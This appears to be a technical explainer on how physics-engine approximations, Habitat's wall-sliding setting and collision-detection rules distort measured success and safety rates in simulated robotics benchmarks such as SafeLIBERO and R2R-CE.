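# Simulator artefacts in safety benchmarks: how implementation defects change measured safety and success rates

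## What a simulated safety benchmark measures and where errors enter

A simulated safety benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that a robot, vehicle or software agent attempts inside a computer model of the world, together with the code that scores each attempt. It measures how often the system completes its task and how often it does something unsafe during the attempt. Researchers use these benchmarks because trials on physical robots are expensive. Such trials are also difficult to reproduce across laboratories, as Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*.

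The policy is the program under test, which turns observations into actions. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in camera images and a written instruction and output robot motions. An episode, or rollout, is one attempt at a task, from the starting state to the verdict.

Both numbers depend on the policy and on a lot of code that the policy's developers didn't write. In *Faster and Better?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) list the parts of a robot manipulation benchmark: the simulation environment, the task specifications, the procedures that set the starting state, the success checkers, the instructions, the expert demonstrations used in training and the evaluation metrics. A fault in any of them can change the score even if the policy stays the same.

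### One episode, from seed to score

Suppose a robot arm has to set a cup down on a table next to a vase. The episode begins with a seed, a number that fixes the random choices. These choices set where the cup stands, how far away the vase is, and perhaps the colour of the table. Two runs with the same seed should present the same task, but they may not. Chen and colleagues found that in RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots, the seed does not control the wording of the instruction the policy receives.

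The policy then receives its first observation, usually rendered camera images, the positions of the arm's joints and the instruction. LIBERO, a widely used tabletop benchmark, does not require a specific version of its physics engine, and changing the version can alter the images the policy receives. The policy uses the observation to compute an action, such as a small displacement of the gripper. The benchmark then converts the numbers in that action into physical units, and a wrong scale factor at this step would make a good policy overshoot the table.

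A low-level controller turns the action into motor commands. A simulated controller can smooth the motion more than a real one does, which can hide a jolt that might have tipped the vase. Chen and colleagues compared a standard VLA with two versions modified to run faster, and measured jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The modified versions' actions had 1.45 and 2.16 times as much jerk as the original's. On a real arm, the executed motion had 1.35 and 1.43 times as much. In simulation, it was slightly smoother than the original's because the software re-timed the path.

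The physics engine then computes how bodies move, advancing the scene in physics steps. These steps last 4 milliseconds in RoboTwin and 2 in LIBERO (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*), so a single action spans tens of them. The length of the step is itself a source of error. NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* for its PhysX engine warns that changing it can significantly change how a scene behaves. Within each step, the engine runs collision detection, which lists the bodies that touch and how deeply they overlap. It can miss a contact or report one that does not exist. Zhou and colleagues traced a false contact of about two centimetres between a can and the wall of a basket.

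During the episode, a success checker reads the simulator's state to test whether the cup is in the right place. Song and colleagues divide this process into measuring quantities, testing conditions on them, and determining when the result is final. An error can enter at any of these points. For example, several RoboTwin checkers read the gripper's commanded opening instead of its fingers' actual position, so a cup still in the robot's grip can count as released. In the benchmarks that Song and colleagues audited, the episode ends at the first state that passes the check, so a premature success result also cuts the safety record short. If the arm then sweeps the vase off the table while withdrawing, the benchmark doesn't record it.

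A separate safety rule checks whether the vase was disturbed. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds safety rules to two existing benchmarks, and counts an object that the task does not involve as disturbed once it has moved more than 5 mm. The paper describes its thresholds as simulator-side proxies. Such proxies can miss a hazard, since a 4 mm nudge passes even if the vase stood at the table's edge.

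Finally, the benchmark combines the verdicts into a success rate, S/N, where S is the number of successes among N scored episodes. Errors can also enter through the choice of which episodes to score. RoboTwin first runs a scripted demonstration on each seed and drops the seed if the demonstration fails, so a simulator fault that makes the demonstration fail removes the scene from the statistics.

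### How a physics engine treats contact

Contact is harder to simulate than free motion. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) sets out three principles that rigid bodies in contact should obey. Bodies push on each other only while they touch, and they never pull (the Signorini condition). Friction cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the force pressing the surfaces together (Coulomb's law). When surfaces slide, friction dissipates as much energy as it can. Together these principles define a problem that is hard to solve and may have many solutions, so most physics engines solve an easier approximation.

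Engines make different approximations. Some replace the smooth cone of permitted friction forces with a pyramid, which biases friction towards the pyramid's corners. MuJoCo, the engine under LIBERO, relaxes the first principle instead. In the idealised form of that relaxation, two bodies sliding past each other begin to push on each other while still separated by a gap equal to the time step times the friction coefficient times the sliding speed. With a 2 ms step, a coefficient of 0.5 and a speed of 1 m/s, the gap is 1 mm. Le Lidec and colleagues say that smaller steps reduce the effect and that roboticists still disagree about how much it matters.

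The *Computation* chapter of MuJoCo's documentation defends the engine's soft contact model. It describes hard and soft contact models as "different approximations to physical reality" and argues that a soft model can be more realistic because real materials deform. This is a reasonable argument for materials such as rubber fingertips, but it doesn't make the engine exact. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) notes that others have observed non-physical artefacts in MuJoCo when objects slip. In a benchmark, the same arm and the same vase can therefore produce different contacts in different engines, even if neither engine has a bug.

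Engines also differ in how they handle overlap between solid objects. Most robotics engines compute the state of the world only at the end of each step, and Le Lidec and colleagues explain that this makes some penetration unavoidable without computationally demanding corrections. A cup descending at half a metre per second travels 2 mm in a 4 ms step, so its base may already be inside the table when the engine first detects the contact.

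The engine must then push the two overlapping bodies apart. MuJoCo does this gradually over several steps, while PhysX tries to do it in one, up to a speed limit that the user can set. The difference is barely noticeable when the overlap is small, but clearing a large overlap of 20 mm in one 4 ms step requires a speed of 5 metres per second. The PhysX guide covers this problem under "Overlapping objects explode" and recommends lowering the speed limit. A simulator artefact is an event like this, which would not happen in the real situation, or a false reading, such as a contact reported between bodies that do not touch.

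Simulators also approximate the shapes of objects. A vase is drawn as a detailed surface, but collisions are detected using a separate, simplified shape that the engine can test quickly. The usual algorithm for measuring the distance between two bodies works only on convex shapes, those without hollows or dents. ROS's *Tips for Modeling Complex Geometries*, a guide for users of the Robot Operating System, explains that MuJoCo draws a convex hull, a tight wrapping, around each model. If a cup is wrapped as one piece, its hollow is filled in and nothing can be put inside it. A vase with a narrow neck gains an invisible bulge around the neck, so the simulator registers a collision when a gripper enters that space, even if it doesn't touch the visible vase.

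Modellers work around this by cutting the object into convex pieces, each of which adds computing time. According to the *Mesh processing* page of the Genesis simulator's documentation, halving the permitted misfit roughly doubles the number of pieces. Every benchmark therefore sets, deliberately or by default, how much error it allows in its shapes.

### Defects, limitations and the gap that remains

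Three different faults can lie behind a misleading score, and they call for different remedies.

An implementation defect is a departure of the benchmark's code from the task or protocol it is meant to implement. Chen and colleagues found one in LIBERO-PRO, a variant of LIBERO with altered tasks, where the policy is told to turn on the stove but the checker records success only if the stove is off. This mismatch is unintended and can be fixed, but fixing it invalidates the old scores for that task.

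A design limitation is subtler because the code works as written, but a rule or setting fails to capture what people take the score to mean. In one RoboTwin task, the robot must pick up a bottle and drop it into a bin, but the checker tests only whether the bottle ends up in the right region. A robot that knocks the bottle off the table and into the bin therefore passes. Whether this is wrong depends on what the reader wants to know, so fixing it requires first deciding what the task should measure.

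The sim-to-real gap is the difference between what a policy does in simulation and what it does in the physical world. Part of it comes from defects and limitations, but some remains even when the code is correct and the rules are sensible. For example, MuJoCo's documentation says that the engine assumes every object recovers its shape before the next contact. A simulated finger that presses twice quickly into soft foam therefore meets the same resistance both times, while a real finger would not. Auditing the benchmark's code would not remove this documented simplification.

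Chen and colleagues draw the boundaries slightly differently and count gaps between simulation and reality, such as unrealistic object masses, among the design limitations. Separating defects from limitations is useful in practice because someone can correct a mass in a settings file, but nobody can make a rigid-body engine reproduce every deformation of a sponge. The distinction is less clear than the definitions suggest, because calling something a defect requires knowing what the benchmark's makers intended, and they have often not written it down. For example, when a checker requires a shoe to point a certain way but the instruction doesn't mention it, Chen and colleagues call it a bug. A reader who thought the benchmark's makers wanted that orientation would blame the instruction instead.

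### The rates, and the robot that never moves

The benchmark records whether each episode succeeds and whether it breaks a safety rule. The success rate is the share of episodes that the success checker accepts. The collision rate is the share in which the collision rule fires at least once. A success is safe if the episode breaks no safety rule, and unsafe otherwise.

None of these rates is enough by itself. Consider three invented policies, each run for 100 episodes with collision as the only safety rule.

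| Policy | Successes | Episodes with a collision | Safe successes | Unsafe successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motionless | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clumsy | 40 | 45 | 15 | 25 |
| Competent | 90 | 30 | 63 | 27 |

The motionless robot has a perfect collision score, and it has no unsafe successes because it never succeeds. The clumsy robot has fewer unsafe successes than the competent one, 25 against 27, even though it collides in 50% more episodes. The unsafe-success rate ignores collisions in failed episodes, which account for 20 of the clumsy robot's collisions. Dividing unsafe successes by total successes corrects the ranking: 62.5% of the clumsy robot's successes were unsafe, compared with 30% of the competent one's.

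Real results show the same pattern. Fan and colleagues ran eighteen policies on LIBERO, and OpenVLA-7B, an older VLA, had the lowest rate of unsafe success, at 10.8%. Yet it broke a rule in 22.6% of its episodes, more than half of which were also failures, and it ranked third from the bottom on the benchmark's violation-severity index. The safe-success rate is the hardest of the four measures to inflate, because a policy can raise it only by completing the task without breaking a rule. But errors in the success checker and the safety rule still affect it.

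### What an imperfect detector does to a collision rate

Let c be the true collision rate, the share of episodes in which the robot really does hit something. Let s be the share of those episodes that the benchmark flags, and f the share of collision-free episodes that it flags by mistake. The measured rate m is then

m = s·c + f·(1 − c)

The first term counts the collisions caught, and the second counts the false alarms. Doctors use the same arithmetic for a screening test, where s is the sensitivity and f is the false-positive rate.

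Suppose a robot collides in 20% of its episodes, and the benchmark detects only a fifth of those collisions and raises no false alarms. The reported collision rate is then m = 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, or 4%. A second robot, tested in a different benchmark, collides in 2% of its episodes. That benchmark detects every collision but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the collision-free episodes, so m = 1 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.069, or 6.9%. The second robot has a higher reported collision rate even though it collides a tenth as often.

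For a very safe robot, c is close to zero and m is close to f. Because of false alarms, no improvement to the policy can bring the measured rate below f. Detection errors also shrink measured differences. If s and f stay fixed, the measured rate changes by s − f times the change in the true rate. In the first benchmark, halving a robot's true collision rate from 20% to 10% would lower its measured rate by only two percentage points.

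If s and f are known, we can recover c from m using c = (m − f)/(s − f). When collisions are rare, the result is sensitive to small errors in f. In the second benchmark, the formula gives the true collision rate of 2% with the correct false-alarm rate of 5%, but gives 3% if the false-alarm rate is taken to be 4%.

Small faults in the engine can make f surprisingly large, because a collision rule marks a whole episode if it fires even once. At 4 ms per step, a one-minute episode has 15,000 steps. If each step had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false contact, about 1.5% of clean episodes would be flagged.

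The formula also applies to success rates, with s as the share of real completions that the checker accepts and f as the share of incomplete attempts that it accepts. In both uses, s and f depend on how the policy moves, so they are not constants of the benchmark. For example, a rule that fires only above a certain force will detect an arm that strikes the vase but miss one that leans on it. Two policies with the same true collision rate can therefore get different scores on the same benchmark.

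## Sliding along walls in the Habitat navigation simulator

Habitat is a simulator from Meta's AI researchers in which policies navigate through 3D scans of real buildings. One of its settings determines what happens when the simulated robot drives into a wall. Changing this setting can halve a policy's success rate and also affects how many collisions a benchmark detects.

### How Habitat moves a robot

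In the navigation tasks discussed here, Habitat treats the robot as an upright cylinder and does not compute forces on it. It works out in advance where the cylinder can stand. According to the AI Habitat documentation page *esp::nav::PathFinder class*, the software divides the scene into small cubes and looks for upper surfaces where the cylinder fits without overlapping anything or hanging over an edge. It leaves out slopes that are too steep and steps that are too high, then covers the remaining area with flat polygons, which form the navigation mesh. The mesh ends roughly one robot radius from each wall, so Habitat can move the robot as a single point and only has to keep that point on the mesh.

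*Beyond the Nav-Graph* introduced a set of tasks in which a policy follows written directions through a building by moving forward 25 cm or turning 15 degrees at a time. An average route takes about 55 actions. For each forward step, Habitat calculates the endpoint and passes it through a filter. If the endpoint is off the mesh and sliding is on, the filter returns the reachable point closest to it, which usually lies further along the wall. If sliding is off, the filter blocks the step instead, and the robot stays at or near its starting point.

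Suppose the robot is touching a wall and tries to move 25 cm forward at an angle of 30 degrees to it. The step would take it 25 × cos 30° = 21.7 cm along the wall and 25 × sin 30° = 12.5 cm into it. Sliding removes only the motion into the wall, so the robot covers 87% of the commanded distance without friction or a change in heading. If the simulator blocks the step instead, the robot stays where it is until the policy outputs a turn.

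Sliding is common in video games because it lets people steer a character smoothly. AI Habitat's *Habitat Challenge 2020* (2020), the announcement of a navigation competition, lists four other research simulators that enable it by default: MINOS, DeepMind Lab, AI2-THOR and the first version of Gibson.

### How policies learned to exploit sliding

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (*Sim2Real Predictivity*, 2019) found the problem while testing whether Habitat scores predict performance on a real robot. They trained nine policies, with different sensors and training settings, to reach a point given by its distance and direction. They tested the policies on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, in a room of 6.5 by 10 metres with tall cardboard obstacles, and repeated the same routes in Habitat, using a scan of the room. Half of the 810 runs were on the real robot, and these took about 40 hours.

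They then calculated the correlation between simulated and real scores across the nine policies. A correlation near 1 means that policies with higher scores in simulation also score higher on the robot, and one near 0 means that simulated scores do not predict real ones. Under the settings of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, which had sliding on, the correlation for success rate was 0.18. All but one of the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates on the robot varied widely.

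Kadian and colleagues traced part of this mismatch to sliding. During training, policies had learned to push against obstacles and glide around them. The benchmark rewarded this through its main metric, success weighted by path length (SPL):

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ)

Here N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeds and 0 if it fails, lᵢ is the length of the shortest route and pᵢ is the length of the route the robot took. Habitat measured each step as a straight line between its start and end. This is accurate along a flat wall, but when the robot slid around a corner, the straight line cut through the obstacle. The recorded route could then be shorter than any the robot could have driven. The real LoCoBot can't take this shortcut because its bump sensors force it to stop on contact.

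The researchers next looked for the simulator settings that best matched reality. They tried sliding on and off, each with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination, sliding off with no movement error, raised the correlation for success rate from 0.18 to 0.844 and the correlation for SPL from 0.603 to 0.875. Of the 36 possible pairs of policies, the number ranked in the wrong order by SPL in simulation fell from nine to five. The average gap between simulated and real SPL across the nine policies also shrank, from 0.14 to 0.05. The challenge settings had no movement error either, so the improvement came from turning sliding off.

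Nine policies are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The usual 95% confidence interval is about −0.55 to 0.75 for a correlation of 0.18 and about 0.41 to 0.97 for 0.844, so the two overlap. Kadian and colleagues also chose the best settings using the same real runs on which they reported the improvement, which tends to make it look larger than it would be on new runs.

Their results also complicate the claim that policies trained with sliding "fail disastrously in the real world". Among the policies that used only a colour camera, the one trained with sliding had a real SPL of 0.61, while the two trained without it had 0.33 and 0.44. The training runs also differed in movement error, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sliding, but training with sliding clearly did not make the policy fail in this room. The evidence against sliding in testing is stronger, because with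 sliding on, simulated success rates were too close to 100% to show which policy would do better on the robot.

In 2020, the Habitat Challenge organisers turned sliding off, removed the robot's position sensor and added random errors to its movements. The winning entry on the point-reaching task succeeded in 28% of its episodes. The results don't isolate the effect of sliding, because the organisers made all three changes at once.

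### Published results under different settings

The challenge's organisers changed their rules, but sliding stayed on by default in Habitat itself. Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, checked the code of six published navigation methods and found that five of them turned sliding off. The exception was FGPrompt, a policy that finds the place where a given photograph was taken. Habitat can combine several configuration files, which makes the final value of a setting hard to trace, so the researchers also ran FGPrompt's code and confirmed that sliding was on.

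This mattered because FGPrompt's result had, surprisingly, made prior training in comparing images seem unnecessary. FGPrompt succeeded in 92% of episodes with a small vision network that learned only by trial and error in the simulator. DEBiT, a much larger policy whose vision network had that prior training, succeeded in 94%.

Monaci and colleagues trained and tested both designs under each setting. With sliding, the FGPrompt design succeeded in 83.6% of episodes and DEBiT in 90.5%. Without sliding, the figures were 31.7% and 81.7%. Removing sliding widened the gap from 7 percentage points to 50 and largely eliminated the case for doing without prior training.

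### Six policies with and without sliding

*Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, October 2026), which introduced the VLN-SAFE benchmark, contains the largest comparison. It tested six published policies on R2R-CE, a standard set of tasks in which the robot follows written directions. Each policy attempted the same 1,839 episodes twice, once with sliding and once with blocking, in the same order and with the same seed. An episode succeeds if the policy stops the robot within 3 metres of the goal, measured along the walkable route. Each episode ends after at most 500 actions.

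The table gives their results in percent. The unsafe share is the percentage of successful episodes with at least one contact. The last column is the success rate multiplied by the share of successful episodes without contact.

| Policy | Success, sliding | Success, blocking | Unsafe share of successes, sliding | Safe-success rate, sliding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5 | 31.4 | 56.8 | 29.2 |
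| ETP-R1 | 64.6 | 50.5 | 41.7 | 37.7 |
| ETPNav | 56.9 | 41.5 | 40.2 | 34.0 |
| StreamVLN | 56.0 | 27.7 | 38.5 | 34.4 |
| CMA | 30.2 | 12.1 | 40.9 | 17.8 |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1 | 10.4 | 41.5 | 12.9 |

Without sliding, every policy's success rate fell, by between 11.7 and 36.1 percentage points. OmniNav had the highest success rate with sliding but came third without it, 19 points behind ETP-R1. Among the papers in Pham and colleagues' survey that report standard results on these tasks, only three state which setting they used. Readers comparing success rates from two papers therefore often can't tell whether both used the same setting.

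With sliding on, between 38.5% and 56.8% of each policy's successful episodes were unsafe, meaning they included contact. OmniNav had the highest success rate but also the highest unsafe share, and it drops to fourth place if only safe successes count. In the typical unsafe success, the first contact came 32% to 46% of the way through the episode, depending on the policy, so contact was not limited to the final approach. ETP-R1's unsafe successes contained five collision steps on average.

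Longer routes made the problem worse. Pham and colleagues also ran ETP-R1 and ETPNav on 1,223 episodes of RxR-CE, a related set of tasks with a different robot body and camera. Nearly four fifths of the successful episodes included contact, and blocking lowered the success rates of ETP-R1 and ETPNav by 39.5 and 34.6 points, respectively.

Blocking reduced the unsafe share for five of the six policies on R2R-CE, even though their collision steps rose from 4.0–8.0% of actions to 13.9–62.4%. The unsafe share fell because the episodes with contact were the most likely to fail. Of the successes that included contact under sliding, 44% to 91% became failures under blocking, compared with 11% to 42% of the contact-free successes.

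It is odd that so many contact-free successes became failures, because an episode in which the robot never touches the edge of the mesh should unfold identically under both settings. Some of these failures probably come from contacts the simulator did not flag, or from randomness in the policies' computations. Such randomness would also turn some failures into successes, so it should have little effect on the overall fall.

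### Two rules for detecting a collision

The figures above rely on Habitat's built-in collision flag. Meta's *object_controls.py*, the file of source code that sets the flag, compares the movement the policy commanded with the movement that the filter allowed. Let p be the robot's starting point, p* the commanded end point and p′ the end point after filtering, all in metres. The flag reports a collision if

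|p′ − p|² + 0.00001 < |p* − p|²

A collision is a step that the filter shortened. The small constant allows for rounding errors. According to a comment in the code, the flag doesn't just check whether the filter moved the end point, because the filter also moves it when the robot climbs stairs without hitting anything.

Habitat provides a flag that indicates whether the previous step caused a collision, but the flag is not always available to the code that runs the policy. Some implementations therefore infer a collision when the robot fails to move. Pham and colleagues reproduced this rule by counting a collision whenever the policy commands a forward step and the robot moves less than 0.1 mm.

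The two rules give different results for the robot that meets a wall at 30 degrees. Habitat's flag counts a collision because the square of the distance moved along the wall (0.217² = 0.047) is less than the square of the commanded distance (0.25² = 0.0625). The displacement rule counts none because the robot moved 21.7 cm, more than two thousand times the rule's threshold. With blocking, the robot would not have moved and both rules would have counted a collision.

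Against a long flat wall, a sliding robot moves less than 0.1 mm only if its heading is within about 0.02 degrees of perpendicular to the wall. The displacement rule therefore detects few collisions except those where the robot has nowhere to slide, such as in a corner. Some benchmarks for robot arms also use displacement to detect collisions, but they measure how far the obstacle moved.

With sliding on, the displacement rule missed between 77.7% and 87.6% of the R2R-CE episodes in which Habitat's flag recorded contact. On the same set of episodes, the share of ETP-R1's successful episodes counted as unsafe was 41.7% using the flag and 6.4% using the displacement rule.

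The size of the error also depends on the policy. The displacement rule detected contact in 22.3% of ETP-R1's flagged episodes, but in only 12.4% of OmniNav's. A comparison based on this rule would therefore favour OmniNav, even though OmniNav has the higher unsafe share according to the flag. Pham and colleagues still find the rule useful for detecting when a robot is stuck, which is closer to what it measures.

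### How far the lower success rates can be trusted

Pham and colleagues did not retrain the six policies with blocking. Part of the fall in success may therefore come from the policies' unfamiliarity with blocking, and policies trained with it might do better.

Monaci and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how much training without sliding helps, though on the task of finding the place shown in a photograph. When they trained DEBiT with sliding and tested it without, its success rate fell from 90.5% to 59.5%. Training it without sliding from the start raised this to 81.7%, recovering about 70% of the loss.

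The smaller FGPrompt design, by contrast, did better when trained with sliding. Tested without sliding, it succeeded in 54.6% of episodes after training with sliding, but in only 31.7% after training without it from the start. Monaci and colleagues suggest that the policy trained without sliding kept getting stuck and so rarely saw the goal during training. Their best result for this design, 65.7%, came from training with sliding first and then without, so sliding can be useful in training even if it is a poor setting for tests.

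Pham and colleagues also found that much of the loss can be recovered without retraining. They built a guard that checks each forward step before the robot takes it. The guard detects obstacles in the depth images and records where earlier steps failed. If a step looks likely to fail, the guard turns the robot towards the nearest clear direction, moves it forward and returns control to the policy. With blocking, the guard raised the success rates of the five policies they tested on R2R-CE by 6.9 to 29.3 points. OmniNav rose from 31.4% to 60.7%, not far below its 67.5% with sliding.

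Most of this gain came from episodes in which the robot had been stuck. For ETP-R1, simply turning away after a blocked step raised success as much as the full guard did. Engineers would probably give a real robot a similar recovery routine. ETPNav's controller already has one, which retries a blocked step in other directions, but Pham and colleagues disabled it in all their runs. The success rates with blocking therefore probably underestimate what a complete robot system could do, just as the rates with sliding overestimate it.

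Most of the contact was unnecessary. With sliding on, the guard removed between 58% and 88% of collision steps in four policies without significantly changing their success rates.

### Contact without force

Habitat's flag records that the mesh shortened a step, but not how hard the robot hit anything, so brushing a curtain and driving into a glass cabinet count equally. The edge of the mesh can also be a ledge too high for the robot rather than a visible surface. When the guard ran with blocking on, between 49% and 62% of the remaining collision steps happened as the robot tried to escape and met a boundary that the depth camera could not detect. Some of what the flag counts as contact may therefore be harmless, or not contact at all, but the flag also misses collisions with people and with any object absent from the mesh.

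These contacts could matter on a physical robot. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) tested policies of this kind on physical robots and found that collisions were a major cause of failure. Some robots hit obstacles outside their camera's field of view, and one hit objects too low for its laser scanner to detect. The survey describes real collisions as "often catastrophic" and notes that most studies avoid the problem because they take place in simulators, where sliding can free a trapped robot. Pham and colleagues have not tested their guard on a physical robot, so it isn't known how many of the contacts they counted would cause damage.

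### An artefact, but not a bug

Sliding is a configurable setting, not a programming error. AI Habitat's *SimulatorConfiguration* documents it as `allow_sliding`, and the simulator has separate functions for moving with and without it, both of which work as described.

Sliding is a simulator artefact because it produces motion that would not happen in reality. The LoCoBot stops when it touches a wall. A robot without bump sensors might scrape along a wall after meeting it at a shallow angle, but friction would slow the robot and the contact could damage the robot or the wall. In Habitat, the agent slides without friction or damage.

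Sliding does no harm in a video game. It becomes a design limitation when a benchmark allows it and presents the success rate as a measure of how well a robot would navigate. FGPrompt is harder to classify. Monaci and colleagues found a configuration file in its code that turned sliding off, but nothing in the code appeared to use it. If FGPrompt's developers meant to use that file, their evaluation had an implementation defect. If the file was left over from an abandoned experiment, they ran the test they intended, and the error was comparing its result with results from policies that could not slide.

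## What counts as a collision in SafeLIBERO

The SafeLIBERO benchmark tests a simulated robot arm on tabletop tasks with an obstacle in the way. It uses movement of the obstacle as evidence of a collision, whereas the displacement rule in navigation uses the robot's failure to move. Several research groups re-ran SafeLIBERO's main safety software in 2026, and some also changed the definition of a collision. The new definitions altered the collision rates more than the ranking of methods.

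### The benchmark and its safety filter

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SafeLIBERO because the arm rarely hits anything in the original LIBERO tasks. SafeLIBERO takes 16 of those tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, and adds everyday objects as obstacles. In Level I of each task, the obstacle stands close to the object the robot has to pick up, and in Level II it blocks the arm's path. Each of the 32 resulting scenarios has 50 episodes with slightly different object positions, for a total of 1,600 episodes.

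The benchmark reports a task success rate and a collision avoidance rate, which is the share of episodes without a collision. A collision does not end the episode, so a robot can knock over the obstacle and still succeed. Episodes last at most 300 control steps (15 seconds), or 550 in the suite of longer tasks.

Hu and colleagues used the benchmark to test AEGIS, a safety filter that sits between a VLA and the robot. At the start of an episode, a vision-language model looks at the scene and the instruction and names the object most likely to obstruct the arm. A detector finds that object in the camera image, and depth readings give its position and size. AEGIS then encloses the obstacle in one ellipsoid and the gripper in another. At each step, it solves a small optimisation problem:

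minimise |u − u_VLA|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −10h

u_VLA is the motion the policy outputs, u is the motion the robot carries out, and h is the gap between the ellipsoids. The constraint limits how fast the gap can close. The gripper can approach the obstacle at up to 1 metre per second when the gap is 10 cm and up to 0.1 metres per second when it is 1 cm. When the gap is zero, the gripper can't get any closer. If the policy's motion already satisfies the constraint, AEGIS leaves it unchanged.

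The base policy was π0.5, a VLA fine-tuned on LIBERO. AEGIS quadrupled its avoidance rate, from 17.1% to 68.9%, and raised its success rate from 57.8% to 67.5%. The paper's abstract gives these gains as "over 50%" and "nearly 10%", meaning percentage points. The project page for *VLSA* reports larger gains, from 18.69% to 77.85% for avoidance and from 50.88% to 68.13% for success. Those figures come from a simpler setting where the policy can move the gripper but not rotate it.

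Hu and colleagues attribute the higher success rate to obstacles staying upright, since a fallen obstacle can hide the object the robot needs. They don't report how many episodes were both successful and free of collisions. AEGIS's two rates, 68.9% and 67.5%, imply only that at least 36.4% of its episodes were both, because the rates add up to 136.4%.

### The 1 mm rule

The paper defines avoidance as the share of "strictly collision-free" episodes but doesn't explain how the simulator recognises a collision. The rule appears in THURCSCT's *SafeLIBERO Benchmark*, the documentation that the developers published with the tasks. Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, used the same rule to test a newer filter and spelled it out. An episode counts as a collision if, at any control step,

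|Δx| + |Δy| + |Δz| > 1 mm

where Δx, Δy and Δz are the changes in the obstacle's position since the start.

If the gripper nudges a milk carton by 0.4 mm along each axis, the sum is 1.2 mm and the episode counts as a collision, even though the carton has moved only √(3 × 0.4²) ≈ 0.7 mm in a straight line. A carton that slides 0.9 mm along a single axis has moved further but doesn't count as a collision. The rule is up to 1.7 times as strict in some directions as in others. This rarely matters, because most collisions are far above the threshold. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests, π0.5 without a filter moved the obstacle by a median of 147.7 mm.

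More seriously, the rule records no collision when the arm pushes firmly on an object without moving it. If a storage box weighs 1 kg and its coefficient of friction with the table is 0.5, the arm can push against its side with almost 5 newtons without shifting it, and can press down on the lid much harder. A force threshold could detect both contacts.

The rule also ignores rotation, so a mug can spin in place without counting as a collision. It checks only one obstacle per scene, so the arm can knock over anything else on the table without lowering the avoidance rate. But it does count some collisions in which the robot never touches the obstacle, for example when the robot pushes a bowl into a bottle.

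Most of these definitions are defensible. Movement is a reasonable sign of danger when the obstacle is a glass of water, and the code does what its documentation describes. SafeVLA-Bench made a similar choice with its 5 mm threshold. The rule becomes a design limitation when readers take the avoidance rate literally, as the share of episodes in which the robot touched nothing it should have avoided.

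### When the benchmark records the starting position

The simulator drops objects into place at the start of an episode. THURCSCT's *main_demo.py*, a demonstration script for the benchmark, therefore keeps the robot idle for the first ten control steps (half a second) while the objects settle.

An object in free fall drops 1 mm in about 14 milliseconds, less than a third of a control step. If the benchmark recorded the starting position before the drop, an obstacle that fell slightly more than a millimetre would count as a collision before the robot had moved. The same would happen to an obstacle that started embedded in the table if the engine pushed it out by more than a millimetre, and either case would be an implementation defect.

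The published material doesn't show whether this happens. The documented collision check compares the obstacle's current position with a stored starting position, but the documentation doesn't show when the code stores that starting position. The demonstration script includes the waiting period but no collision check. Agarwal and Raghunathan refer only to the "initial" position.

The results rule out a widespread problem. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) lists AEGIS's results for each scenario. In four scenarios, AEGIS avoided collisions in every episode, so settling cannot have triggered the rule there. Across the whole benchmark, one version of Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter, which was given the obstacle's exact position and shape, had a collision rate of 14.44%. Settling can therefore have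 triggered the rule in at most that share of episodes in those tests.

### Raising the threshold to 10 mm

AEGIS protects only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit obstacles. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter also protects the wrist and forearm and can track a moving obstacle. On SafeLIBERO, the collision rate was 83.44% without a filter, 30.75% with AEGIS and 27.00% with their filter. The first two rates correspond to avoidance rates of 16.6% and 69.3%, close to the 17.1% and 68.9% that Hu and colleagues reported.

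Agarwal and Raghunathan tested how much the results depend on tiny nudges by replaying recorded episodes and counting a collision only if the obstacle moved 10 mm. The published comparison covers two versions of the filter that differ only in which parts of the arm they protect. With a 1 mm threshold, the version that protects only the gripper collided in 31.31% of episodes and the version that also protects the wrist and forearm collided in 25.19%, a gap of 6.12 percentage points. With a 10 mm threshold, the gripper-only version still collided more often, by 5.12 points.

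Agarwal and Raghunathan do not give the collision rates at 10 mm, but more than nine in ten of the unfiltered policy's collisions exceeded that distance, so its rate must have stayed above 75%. The replay did not include AEGIS, so it doesn't show whether their filter would keep its lead of less than four points over AEGIS at the higher threshold.

### Movement without contact

Agarwal and Raghunathan also compared the 1 mm rule with MuJoCo's record of contacts between the robot and the obstacle. They used a modified benchmark with six conditions. In five of them, the obstacle moves along a set path, and the rule measures how far it departs from that path. They tested four systems, including OSCBF, an older filter that adjusts the torques at the robot's joints.

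The table gives percentages of all episodes. The last column is the difference between the other two.

| System | Collisions by the 1 mm rule | Collisions with recorded contact | Collisions without recorded contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 65.62 | 53.85 | 11.77 |
| OSCBF | 48.96 | 31.86 | 17.10 |
| AEGIS | 35.74 | 23.61 | 12.13 |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter | 27.27 | 13.17 | 14.10 |

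The ranking is the same whether or not a collision requires contact. But the frequency of collisions without contact hardly varies with the quality of the filter, so they make up less than a fifth of the unfiltered policy's collisions and more than half of those with Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter. If they were all false alarms, no filter could bring the measured collision rate below the rate at which they occur.

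Some collisions without recorded contact are probably real, since a robot can hit the obstacle with an object it is carrying. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter reduces collisions by 58% under the 1 mm rule, but by 76% if only those with recorded contact count.

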